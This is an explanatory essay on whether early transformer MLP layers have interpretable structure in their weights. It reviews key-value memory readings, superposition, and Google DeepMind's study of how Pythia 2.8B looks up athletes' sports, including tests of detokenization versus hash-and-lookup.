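# Do the weights of early transformer MLP layers contain structure worth interpreting?

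## What early MLP layers compute, and what is disputed about them

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. Many papers call the MLP layer a "feed-forward layer". MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

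Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes from its weights. It has had more success with attention than with MLP layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers without MLP layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), partly because they had made so little progress in understanding those layers.

Early MLP layers appear to combine the tokens of a name, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", into a vector from which later layers can retrieve facts about the person. In December 2023, a team at Google DeepMind guessed that the weights doing this contain little interpretable structure. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what counts as structure.

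### The layer and the stream it adds to

At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token. Every layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In "Michael Jordan", the stream at "Jordan" starts as the embedding of "Jordan" alone. Attention adds information about "Michael" from the previous position. MLP layers can then add a vector that represents "plays basketball", which later layers can use. The sport is an attribute, meaning a property of a named entity that the model can recall.

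An MLP layer is a matrix, a nonlinearity and a second matrix. Its hidden units are its neurons, and there are usually four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the layer as a sum over neurons, which in slightly simpler notation is:

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x + b₁) v₁ + f(k₂·x + b₂) v₂ + … + f(kₘ·x + bₘ) vₘ + c

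Here x is the stream at one position and m is the number of neurons. Neuron i has a vector of input weights kᵢ and a vector of output weights vᵢ. The layer takes the dot product of x with kᵢ, which measures how far x points in the direction of kᵢ, and adds a constant bᵢ. The function f then cuts off low values. ReLU, its simplest form, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which multiplies vᵢ. So the input weights determine when a neuron is active, and the output weights determine what it contributes. Many recent models use a gated form, SwiGLU, which also multiplies the activation by the dot product of x with a second vector of input weights, but each neuron still contributes one number times one output vector.

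Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives a minimal example, a neuron that computes ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1). The neuron outputs 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. If its output weights point along the "plays basketball" direction, it adds that attribute for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Smith.

The cut-off is necessary here. Suppose the layer were linear and scored each name as the sum of a first-name part and a surname part. The scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would then have the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both totals contain the same four parts. If the layer gave both basketball players a high score, it would also give one to at least one of the scrambled names.

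### MLP layers as memories

Discussions of what these weights store usually start from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Geva, Schuster and colleagues observed that the sum above is almost the formula for a key-value memory, which compares a query with stored keys and returns a blend of the matching values. Each neuron is one entry, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as the value. Unlike a standard neural memory, an MLP layer does not make its matching scores add up to one, so any number of entries can contribute at full strength.

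"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per MLP layer. The researchers chose 160 neurons at random, retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In higher layers, the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows.

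Geva and colleagues found the values harder to interpret than the keys. They converted each neuron's output weights, its value, into a ranking of next words and checked whether the top word matched the word that came after the text that most strongly activated the neuron. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to about 3.5 per cent in higher layers, where chance would give 0.0004 per cent. They suggest that lower layers do not use the same coordinates as the model's output. That is plausible, since the layers above use an early layer's output, but it leaves the values in the early half of the model uninterpreted, even though the keys there can be interpreted.

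Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, read the same weights differently. For them the key is the whole list of activations that a name produces across the layer, and the layer's second matrix, W, is a linear memory that turns this list into a value. If the columns of K are keys and the columns of V are the values that should go with them, the best-fitting matrix in the least-squares sense is W = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*) they add a single rank-one matrix:

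Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ

The vector Λ makes Ŵk\* equal v\* exactly while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. This edit can make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris.

The two readings differ on where a fact is stored. On the per-neuron view, the table has m rows, which one can inspect one at a time. On the whole-matrix view, a fact is a pattern over many neurons, and no single neuron has to mean anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) points out that the second view allows infinitely many keys, and that the two views coincide if the neurons are sparsely active.

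Successful edits do not settle which reading is right, because a new entry in a memory can take a quite different form from the existing ones. In an example from Benz and colleagues, the first sign of Elon Musk's birthplace, South Africa, appears at layer 39 of GPT-2 XL. After they edited the model to answer "Germany", that answer already ranked first at layer 24. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the edit added a new association over the old one instead of rewriting it.

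### Superposition

Both readings have a capacity problem. A model may well hold more facts than it has neurons, and a matrix with m inputs can store at most m linearly independent keys without errors. The likely solution is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by having features share them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activation space.

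In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readout is 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two, and a ReLU with a small negative bias removes all of this interference. If two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, the readout is 0.62 for the inactive feature between them and only 0.19 for each active one. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. Facts about people fit this condition well,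 since a model almost never needs Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same position.

The function f acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to align with individual neurons. Superposition works against this and leaves many neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it and rotating the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

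### Probes and ablation

Most of the evidence about early layers comes from two tools. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether a property can be read from them. For example, researchers might collect the residual stream at the last token of 1,500 athletes' names, train a classifier to predict the sport from 80 per cent of these vectors, and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well on the held-out names, a later layer could extract the sport with one matrix multiplication, but the result doesn't show whether any later layer does so.

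Ablation tests what a component contributes by altering it and measuring the effect on the model's output. In mean ablation, a researcher replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. If a neuron's activation averages 0.4 and rises to 3 on baseball players, mean ablation holds it at 0.4 on every input, and any drop in the model's accuracy on baseball players measures how much that accuracy depended on the rise. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) explains that the average is a better replacement than zero because zero may be highly unusual for that component and so act as a strong signal itself. Researchers can also ablate a single path, so that one layer receives the average of another layer's output and everything else receives the true output. However, a whole vector of averages may also be a state that the network never reaches in normal use.

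### The claim of December 2023

A Google DeepMind team spent months studying how one model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays, and mostly failed to find the mechanism. The team's overall picture was that early layers perform detokenization, meaning they combine several adjacent tokens into a representation of the word or entity that the tokens spell. This representation, called a multi-token embedding, is a vector from which the entity's attributes can be read linearly.

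The team then makes the disputed claim. It guesses that there "isn't much more interpretable structure" to discover in the parameters or internal workings of these layers, though it says "we can't rule it out". Its examples of such structure are sparsity and meaningful intermediate representations. An intermediate representation is anything the network computes between the input tokens and the final attribute.

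The team compares early MLP layers to the token embedding table, which has one row per token, typically around 50,000 rows. The rows can have plenty of structure, such as a direction for positive sentiment. But there is no further mechanism to explain in how the table produces a row, because it is a lookup table, which stores a separate output for each input and has no rule shorter than the list itself. The team guesses that early MLP layers act as a lookup table for names, so their outputs are worth studying but their mechanism is only the list.

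Pythia runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token and literally acts as a second token embedding, which is how Google DeepMind's team treats it. The comparison to an embedding is looser for the layers that look up athletes, because they receive a mixture of two or more tokens. Each row of an embedding table has its own parameters, so one could change the row for "Jordan" without changing any other. An MLP layer has to fit all its names into shared weights, and how it packs them in is a question that doesn't arise for the table.

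The claim was proposed as a guess, extrapolated from one type of fact. It holds that the vectors coming out of early layers are interpretable, and that only the weights producing them may not be.

### Four things that "structure" could mean

The simplest structure would be for only a few neurons to matter on each input. One could show this by mean-ablating all but perhaps twenty neurons and finding that the model still names Michael Jordan's sport. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two scores for such tests. Faithfulness is 1 if the chosen neurons alone reproduce the full model's behaviour, and completeness is 0 if removing them disrupts that behaviour as much as removing all the neurons.

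Counting active neurons is a poor way to measure how many neurons a task needs. Geva and colleagues found that 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, or hundreds, are active on a typical input, but many of them may be irrelevant to the task. Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations in a middle layer and recovered 16 per cent of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Ten neurons are therefore far too few to reproduce a layer's whole output, though they might be enough for one attribute.

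Weights can also be dense in the neuron basis but sparse in another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has no zeros, but it becomes diagonal, with entries 3 and 1, when its inputs and outputs are described by their sum and difference. Evidence for this kind of sparsity would be a set of new components, most likely far more of them than there are neurons, of which only a handful are needed for any one name. Researchers find such components by training them, for example by fitting a wide, sparsely active substitute called a transcoder to the layer's inputs and outputs. The transcoder may, however, contain structure that the original layer lacks. Ye and colleagues report that most transcoder features have no similar counterpart among the original neurons. Training could have introduced those features, but the same result would appear if the layer's real features were in superposition.

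A computation could be sparse without having intermediate representations that a person could name, so meaningful intermediate representations need separate evidence. An example would be a property such as "is an American athlete", which is neither in the input ("the first name is Michael") nor the answer ("plays basketball"). A probe would have to find this property partway through the early layers, and ablating it would have to damage the final answer.

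Finally, the computation could follow an easily described algorithm even if its intermediate states are meaningless. The standard example is hashing, which turns any input into an output that looks random. Early layers might hash names, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith get almost unrelated vectors despite sharing a first name, and later layers could match those vectors against stored ones. If the early layers did nothing but hash, they would process famous and invented names the same way, and a probe for the athlete's sport would stay at chance until the matching began.

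Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes another scheme, in an MLP built by hand. The layer compares a query with all stored keys and returns a sum of their values, weighted by similarity. The correct key's value dominates the sum because the other keys score low.

The December 2023 wording gives sparsity and meaningful intermediate representations as its examples. Neither is an organising scheme, so finding hashing in these layers would not contradict either example. It would still count against the broader comparison with an embedding table, which has no such scheme.

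### How early is early

Google DeepMind's team uses "early" to mean roughly the first 10 to 20 per cent of a model's layers. In Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the lookup they studied runs through MLP layers 2 to 6. They note that they could have ended the lookup circuit almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15, because accuracy rose fairly smoothly as they included more layers.

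Other researchers define early layers differently. The "early site" in Meng and colleagues is in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, with its strongest effect at layer 15 of 48, and is early only relative to a second site near the output. Geva and colleagues count more than half of their model's layers as lower layers.

The term "early layer" is not useful for very small models, since the first ten to twenty per cent of a two-layer transformer is less than half a layer. If a model has a single MLP layer, that layer is both the first and the last, so it has to assemble words from tokens and also push the output towards the next word. Researchers often study such models because they can inspect every weight, but what they find may relate to either function.

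## Where the lookup happens in a trained model

The claim about early layers rests mainly on *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a five-post Google DeepMind study of how a model looks up facts about athletes. The study gives much better evidence for where the lookup happens than for how it works.

### The athletes

Each prompt began with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". A second line named another athlete and stopped before the sport, which was always baseball, basketball or American football. Google DeepMind chose golf so that the example would not favour any of the three answers. Without an example, the model often continued with "his" or "her". Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task for many athletes.

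Athletes' names are useful for studying lookup because different people share a first name or surname. A model can't store Michael Jordan's sport in the embedding of "Jordan" without giving it to every other Jordan, so it has to combine the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can look up the sport. Sports also provide hundreds of examples for each answer, which most kinds of facts do not.

The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model put more than 50 per cent probability on the correct sport, so the full model scores 100 per cent on them. The filter probably also lets in some lucky guesses. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 of the athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, about 333 of its picks would be right. Requiring 50 per cent confidence should exclude many of these, but probably not all, and there is no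 stored fact to find for those that remain.

Nanda and colleagues also concede that 1,500 facts are few compared with the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of the five MLP layers they ended up studying. Many different accounts of what those neurons do could fit the same 1,500 answers. This is a bigger problem for explaining how the lookup works than for locating it.

### Working back from the answer

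An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from selected earlier positions through a linear map. The team first looked for the heads and MLP layers that directly affect the answer at the last token of the prompt. For a prompt about Tim Duncan, who plays basketball, they replaced one component's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a prompt about George Brett, who plays baseball. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "basketball" over "baseball".

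Only a few components had much effect. The attention heads among them mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name, and their outputs push directly towards the correct sport. So information about the sport must already be at that token when these heads read it.

Head 20 in layer 16 was the most important attention head. It reads the sport from the name and passes it to the end of the prompt. It also writes to the residual stream at the name, and the next five most important heads get much of their effect from reading that output.

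Once the positions a head attends to are fixed, the head is a linear map. The model's last step, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, is also linear if one ignores a rescaling of the stream. The team multiplied the two maps together for the tokens "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear classifier from the model's own weights. When this classifier replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent.

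This classifier is a step the model itself performs, unlike an ordinary probe. It also needed no training on the athletes, so it could hardly overfit to them.

*Summing Up The Facts* (2024) examines how later heads combine such information. Given a question about which country the Colosseum is in, some heads extract attributes of the Colosseum, including "gladiators" and "Italy". Others respond to the word "country" and promote many countries, and mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The model adds up these contributions, and both sources promote "Italy". Nanda and colleagues cite a related finding that the heads extract an athlete's sport even when the question is about something else. The stream at a name thus appears to hold multiple attributes, and later heads extract some of them whether or not the prompt requires them.

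### What the team could remove

The team then applied the same classifier to earlier layers. At the last token of the name, it identified the sport with about 90 per cent accuracy by layer 6, and accuracy levelled off around layer 8. The team next had to find out which parts of the model below that point were necessary.

The classifier lost little accuracy when the team gave the model only a start-of-text marker and a name, so the text before the name was largely unnecessary. The model looks up Michael Jordan's sport when it processes "Michael Jordan", even if nothing before the name suggests a question about sport.

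Ablating the attention heads in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic for recall, but mean-ablating all attention from layer 2 onwards did only slight damage. This suggests that attention layers 0 and 1 bring the earlier tokens of the name to its last position, and the MLP layers then work on the result there. MLP layer 1 also mattered little, since mean-ablating it lowered recall by about four percentage points.

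For athletes with two-token names, the team simplified the model further by fixing each head's attention to each position in layers 0 and 1 at its average, so it no longer varied with the input. The input to layer 2 then becomes the sum of one vector for the first name, another for the surname, and a constant. The two vectors come from separate tables, so "Duncan" contributes differently as a first name than as a surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 process this sum, each adding its output to the stream, and the classifier predicts the sport from the result.

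| What remains of the model | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy with more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone, no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |
| Two-token names only, input reduced to a sum of two vectors | 86% | – |

The last row shows the reduced model, which Google DeepMind reports as 86 per cent accurate "on a filtered dataset". This figure is higher than the 81 per cent above it, probably because it covers only two-token names, which are easier to assemble.

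A probe trained on the summed tokens, before any of the five layers, gets about 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Some names reveal the sport through a single token, such as a surname that only one famous athlete has. MLP layers 2 to 6 seem to add most of the remaining accuracy, but the 50 and the 86 per cent come from different classifiers, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of what those layers add.

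The result is strong in that five MLP layers and a sum of two vectors recover the sport of most of these athletes, but it is less convincing about where the lookup ends. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 also have large effects on what head 20 reads. The team's explanation is that these layers amplify a sport that earlier layers have already found, which may well be right for most athletes. But adding layers after layer 6 raises accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent, so for about one athlete in eleven the later layers turn a wrong answer into a right one. They could do this by amplifying a correct signal that other signals had outweighed, or by doing further lookup, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

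The other limit is that the circuit comes from one model, released in 2023. AutoCircuit, a software library for studying circuits, includes code for reproducing it (*sports players official*), but that code accepts only the deduplicated version of Pythia 2.8B. The code makes the result easier to check but doesn't extend it to newer models.

### Embeddings for more than one token

To produce a multi-token embedding, the model has to select the right unit from the most recent tokens. In "the athlete Michael Jordan" the unit is two tokens long, and in "Queen Elizabeth II" it is three. The older idea of a contextual embedding represents what a word means in its sentence, whereas a multi-token embedding for "Michael Jordan" would be the same in any sentence. Models probably blend the two, and they may need to, because more than one well-known person is called Michael Jordan. The team guesses that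 the model either ignores the less famous one or looks up a combined vector that later layers disambiguate.

A model doesn't need to combine tokens to recall every athlete's sport. Anthropic's interpretability team studied this in a March 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, using features extracted from a model by training a separate network. Some features that respond to the ends of names, such as "Judas Priest" or "John Cena", contributed significantly to the model's answers for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth, but not for Serena Williams. The researchers suspected that the model associates tennis with "Serena" alone, so they replaced athletes' surnames with "Smith" and asked for the sport again. One of these features had contributed for exactly those athletes whose answers did not survive the change. The researchers tried only a handful of names, but the result suggests that a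 model may use a single-token lookup where one token is distinctive enough and a combination where it isn't. It also helps explain why the probe on Pythia's summed tokens did better than chance.

Evidence that early layers assemble words goes beyond athletes. In slides from January 2026, the Bau Lab describes models as writing the meaning of a multi-token word at the position of its last token, citing *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) and *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Lexical Items in LLMs* (Feucht et al., 2024). A common picture of a model's layers also puts detokenization first, followed by middle layers that build up features, later layers that turn these into predictions, and final layers that sharpen the result.

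This literature is better evidence for roughly where the lookup happens than for interpretable structure in the weights. If a word's meaning appears at its last token after a few layers, something in those layers put it there, but it could have done so through a few interpretable neurons or thousands of uninterpretable ones. The residual stream at the last token might look the same either way.

### One table or many combinations

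The comparison between early layers and an embedding table is exact for the first MLP layer in Pythia, because its input depends only on the current token. Replacing the layer with a second table that stores its output for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens would not change the model's behavior.

Researchers often treat the first MLP layer of other models as an extended embedding too. In GPT-2 this can only be an approximation, because the first attention layer runs before the first MLP layer and can mix in other tokens. The evidence is also rather informal. Removing the first MLP layer ruins GPT-2's predictions, while removing any other MLP layer does far less damage, and tasks that depend on a token's identity tend to depend on this layer. These results fit an extended embedding, but a layer that combined neighbouring tokens could matter just as much. A better test would be to replace the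 layer's output with one fixed vector per token and measure how much worse the predictions get.

The layers that look up athletes take combinations of tokens as input, and 50,000 tokens can form 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. If each pair had its own row of 2,500 numbers, roughly the width of Pythia's residual stream, the table would contain over six trillion numbers, while the whole model has 2.8 billion parameters.

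A larger vocabulary would not remove the problem. The Bau Lab points out that even a tokenizer with an entry for every word would need several tokens for concepts that take several words, such as most people's names.

Nanda and colleagues accept that one can technically describe an entire language model as a lookup table over strings, and that this is not a productive way to think about it. But they consider only the names of known entities, which are far fewer than all possible strings, so a table with one row per known name is a reasonable size.

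That restriction makes the comparison workable but leaves out part of what the layers do. The two-token athletes have about 100 first names and about 100 surnames, which can form about 10,000 full names. Most of these don't belong to anyone the model has learned about. A table of known names has no row for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", but the MLP layers produce a vector for each, using the same weights that handle Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

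### Whether early layers read only nearby tokens

If early layers only assembled words and names, the stream at each token would depend almost entirely on the last few tokens. This hypothesis is stronger than the one about athletes because it covers all text and rules out other work in the same layers. Nanda and colleagues tested it on passages from the Pile, a large text dataset, by recording the stream at a token with the full passage before it, and again with only the nearest zero to nine tokens.

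At each layer they compared the two versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They first subtracted the average stream, because streams at different tokens share a large component that would make them look similar whatever the context.

Even with several preceding tokens, similarity at layer 0 was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, and it declined gradually until about layer 10 of 32. With no preceding tokens it was much lower from the start, so the early layers do use a token's neighbours. Truncation made the most difference at punctuation marks and common words such as "and" and "of". Those tokens need little assembly, so the model can start using wider context there immediately.

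These numbers are less impressive than they look. A cosine similarity of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the full-context vector's squared length outside the direction of the truncated-context vector, because 0.9 squared is 0.81. And in Pythia, any effect of distant text at layer 0 must come from attention, not from the MLP layer.

The gradual decline is also doubtful evidence of specialisation. If every layer read equally far back, each would add a little distant information, the differences would accumulate, and similarity would still fall with depth. The team replies that just after layer 0, similarity is already much higher with five tokens than with the current token alone. This shows that nearby tokens matter more, but information from near and distant tokens could still enter at the same layers. The curves for five and ten tokens in fact fall almost together, though both contexts are short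 and the test can't detect a boundary at, say, fifty tokens.

*Positional kernels of attention heads* measures how far each attention head attends and finds several patterns in a model's first layer. Some heads attend mostly to the nearest tokens, which is useful for recognising short phrases, while others spread their attention over a long stretch of text. Heads in later layers fall into the same basic categories, which is evidence against a clean progression from local to distant attention across layers. However, a head's range doesn't show how much its output matters.

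The account of athletes needs only a narrower kind of locality, in which the early layers produce much the same vector for a name whatever text comes before it. The earlier experiment with names alone is better evidence for this. There, the sport could be read from Pythia's activations with almost no other text in the prompt.

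## Tests of how the early layers do the lookup

After reducing the lookup to five MLP layers acting on the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, Google DeepMind's team tried to work out what those layers do with the sum. The team compared two hypotheses, "single-step detokenization" and "hash and lookup". It didn't expect either to be exactly true, but stated both in a strong form so that experiments could refute them.

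### Two ways to look up an athlete

In single-step detokenization, a neuron recognises a combination of name tokens by itself and writes facts about that person to the residual stream. A neuron that computes ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1) could do this for Michael Jordan. But a model with one neuron per athlete would soon run out of neurons, so the hypothesis gives each neuron several athletes and each athlete several neurons. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan could compute:

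ReLU(is_michael + is_tim + is_jordan + is_duncan − 1)

This neuron is active whenever "Michael" or "Tim" occurs with "Jordan" or "Duncan", so it also responds to Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. Whenever it is active, it writes facts about both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, so it adds some of Duncan's facts to the model's representation of Jordan.

These errors matter less if different neurons group the athletes differently. Suppose twenty neurons respond to Michael Jordan, and each also responds to a different second athlete. His name then produces twenty contributions towards his own facts and only one towards each other athlete's facts. The name "Tim Jordan" activates just one of the twenty neurons.

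Under this hypothesis, every important neuron reads the name directly and writes facts directly. A single wide layer could do the whole lookup, so the five layers would work in parallel. Each neuron should also matter about equally for every fact about an athlete, because it recognises the person rather than any particular attribute.

In hash and lookup, early layers hash each name into a code nearly orthogonal to every other name's code, and later layers match these codes to facts. Different facts about a person can then depend on different neurons. For example, one neuron might respond to the codes of all basketball players, and another to the codes of everyone who played in Chicago.

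### Why a neuron that adds names makes mistakes

A model might need hashing because a neuron that reads the sum of two name vectors can only add up a score for each, so it faces the same problem as a linear layer. Suppose the neuron is active when the total is above a threshold t. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both score above t, their totals add up to more than 2t. The totals for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same sum, so at least one of them must also be above t. For example, if "Michael" and "Duncan" each score 3, "Jordan" and "Tim" each score 1, and t is 3.5, both real players score 4, but Michael Duncan scores 6. The nonlinearity can't fix this because it acts only after the neuron has added the scores.

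Hashed names avoid the problem. If the codes are orthogonal and have length 1, a baseball neuron's input weights can be the sum of all baseball players' codes. The dot product of these weights with a code is then 1 if the code belongs to a baseball player and 0 otherwise.

The proof applies to one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show that a model has to hash. The twenty overlapping neurons in the earlier example each make mistakes, but together they identify Michael Jordan.

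*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how many neurons one layer needs, with this kind of sharing, to compute the AND of every pair among m yes-or-no inputs. With a separate neuron for each pair, 200 name tokens would require 19,900 neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the inputs and is active if at least two of them are present. To find out whether "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. If few inputs are present at once, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of m.

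Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights can recover the AND of any pair with a small error. This supports Google DeepMind's view that a randomly initialised layer should be decent at hashing and that storing the facts is the hard part.

However, their theorems concern very large m. The width in the hand-built construction includes a factor of (log m)⁸, which is over 600,000 for 200 tokens with natural logarithms. The true requirement may be much lower, but we can't tell from the theorem whether a layer of about 10,000 neurons, as in Pythia 2.8B, is wide enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses one step or several.

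### Whether the layers depend on one another

If single-step detokenization were right, MLP layers 2 to 6 wouldn't need each other's outputs. The Google DeepMind team mean-ablated the path between each pair of these layers but left intact the direct paths to the heads that extract the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the path started at MLP layer 2.

The damage was clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy. Loss rises as the model gives less probability to the correct next token, but accuracy changes only when a wrong sport becomes more probable than the right one. This pattern is expected if many components contribute to the same answer, because removing one contribution is rarely enough to change which sport is most probable.

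A version of single-step detokenization could still be true despite this result. Suppose MLP layer 2 always doubled the surname's vector. Layer 3 could have weights that allow for the doubling and still read the name directly. Mean ablation would remove the doubling and disrupt layer 3, even though layer 2 had looked nothing up. The team therefore treats the drop as weak evidence against the hypothesis, though they would have counted the absence of a drop as strong evidence for it.

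A more specific test asks whether the neurons that write the sport also compute the AND of the name tokens. For this the team used a measure called non-linear excess. For Michael Jordan it is:

E(Michael, Jordan) − E(other, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) + E(other, other)

Here E is a neuron's average activation over names of the given kind, and "other" means any different first name or surname. The table gives the result for three simple units.

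| Unit | Both tokens | "Jordan" only | "Michael" only | Neither | Non-linear excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

The team combined the roughly 100 first names and 100 surnames of its two-token athletes. For each athlete, the first average covers a single name, the next two cover about 100 names each, and the last covers about 10,000.

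The team then compared each neuron's excess before and after the nonlinearity, which in Pythia is GELU, a smooth approximation to ReLU. If the excess is 0.8 before GELU and 1 after it, earlier layers computed most of the AND and the neuron added only 0.2. For each neuron whose excess increased, the team weighted the increase by the neuron's direct effect on the sport as read by head 20 in layer 16, the most important of the heads that extract the sport. It then added up the weighted increases.

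If the neurons that write the sport computed the ANDs themselves, this sum should roughly equal the total non-linear excess that reaches the head. The median ratio of the sum to that total was about 23 per cent, so most of the AND was already present in these neurons' inputs.

The calculation takes a difference of differences of differences, and the team made many subjective choices about which neurons to include. It also set any negative excess before GELU to zero. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a neuron might use the dip to compute an AND that this rule undercounts. The team reports that the result was robust to these choices, and that attempts to allow for the dip still gave ratios far from 1. It calls the result strong evidence against single-step detokenization, but is wary of relying on such a complex experiment.

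The low ratio is good evidence that later neurons use the results of earlier ones, but it reveals little about what those results are. They might be codes for individual people. Or a neuron in layer 3 might respond to Michael Jordan and weakly write "plays basketball", which a neuron in layer 5 then amplifies. The amplifying neuron would also lower the ratio, because the AND was already in its input, but the intermediate state would only be a weaker version of the answer. A meaningful intermediate representation in the sense of the December 2023 claim would have to be something else, such as "is an American athlete".

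### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

Single-step detokenization also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. Google DeepMind's team found it difficult to collect other facts for many athletes, so it tested nine facts about Michael Jordan:

- his sport, basketball
- his league, the NBA
- his team, the Chicago Bulls
- his shirt number, 23
- the year the NBA drafted him, 1984
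- the year he played at the Olympics, 1992
- the state where he went to college, North Carolina
- the team he owned, the Charlotte Hornets
- the film he starred in, *Space Jam*

The team mean-ablated every neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6, one at a time, at the token "Jordan". For each fact it recorded how much the log probability of the correct answer changed. Then, for each pair of facts, it correlated the neurons' effects on one with their effects on the other.

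The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between 1984 and 1992. The team suspects that these two correlate because both answers are years. Scatter plots of the effects showed no relationship that the correlation coefficients missed.

Single-step detokenization predicts correlations that are clearly positive but not perfect. The neurons that recognise Michael Jordan should help with all nine facts on balance, but one that also responds to Tim Duncan would help with "basketball" and "NBA" and might interfere with "1984". If single neurons do recognise Jordan, each seems to write only some of his facts.

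The result is surprisingly negative, however, because under most accounts, including hash and lookup, one would expect facts as closely related as "plays basketball" and "plays in the NBA" to share neurons. The model might store them separately, or ablating one neuron at a time might be too noisy to detect the sharing, for example because other components compensate for the missing neuron. The team raises compensation as a possible problem, but points out that the simple form of single-step detokenization allows one to ablate each neuron independently.

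The single-step picture is still a common way to explain factual recall. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a hypothetical neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose output weights add San Francisco, 1937 and the designer Joseph Strauss all at once. The interventions the paper cites show that MLP layers enrich the representation of an entity, but they don't show that one neuron writes all the facts.

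Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence for such neurons in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*). They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" to look for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 well-known entities. For 99 per cent of the entities, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28.

They then multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number, as low as −3. When they did this to Barack Obama's neuron, a score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar check.

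Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in each question with "X", set the model's activations at the "X" to an average over entities, and activated the original entity's neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model had ranked a correct answer among its top five predictions when the name was present. With the name replaced, a correct answer was still in the top five for 63 per cent of the questions, compared with 2 per cent when the researchers activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the 63 per cent somewhat.

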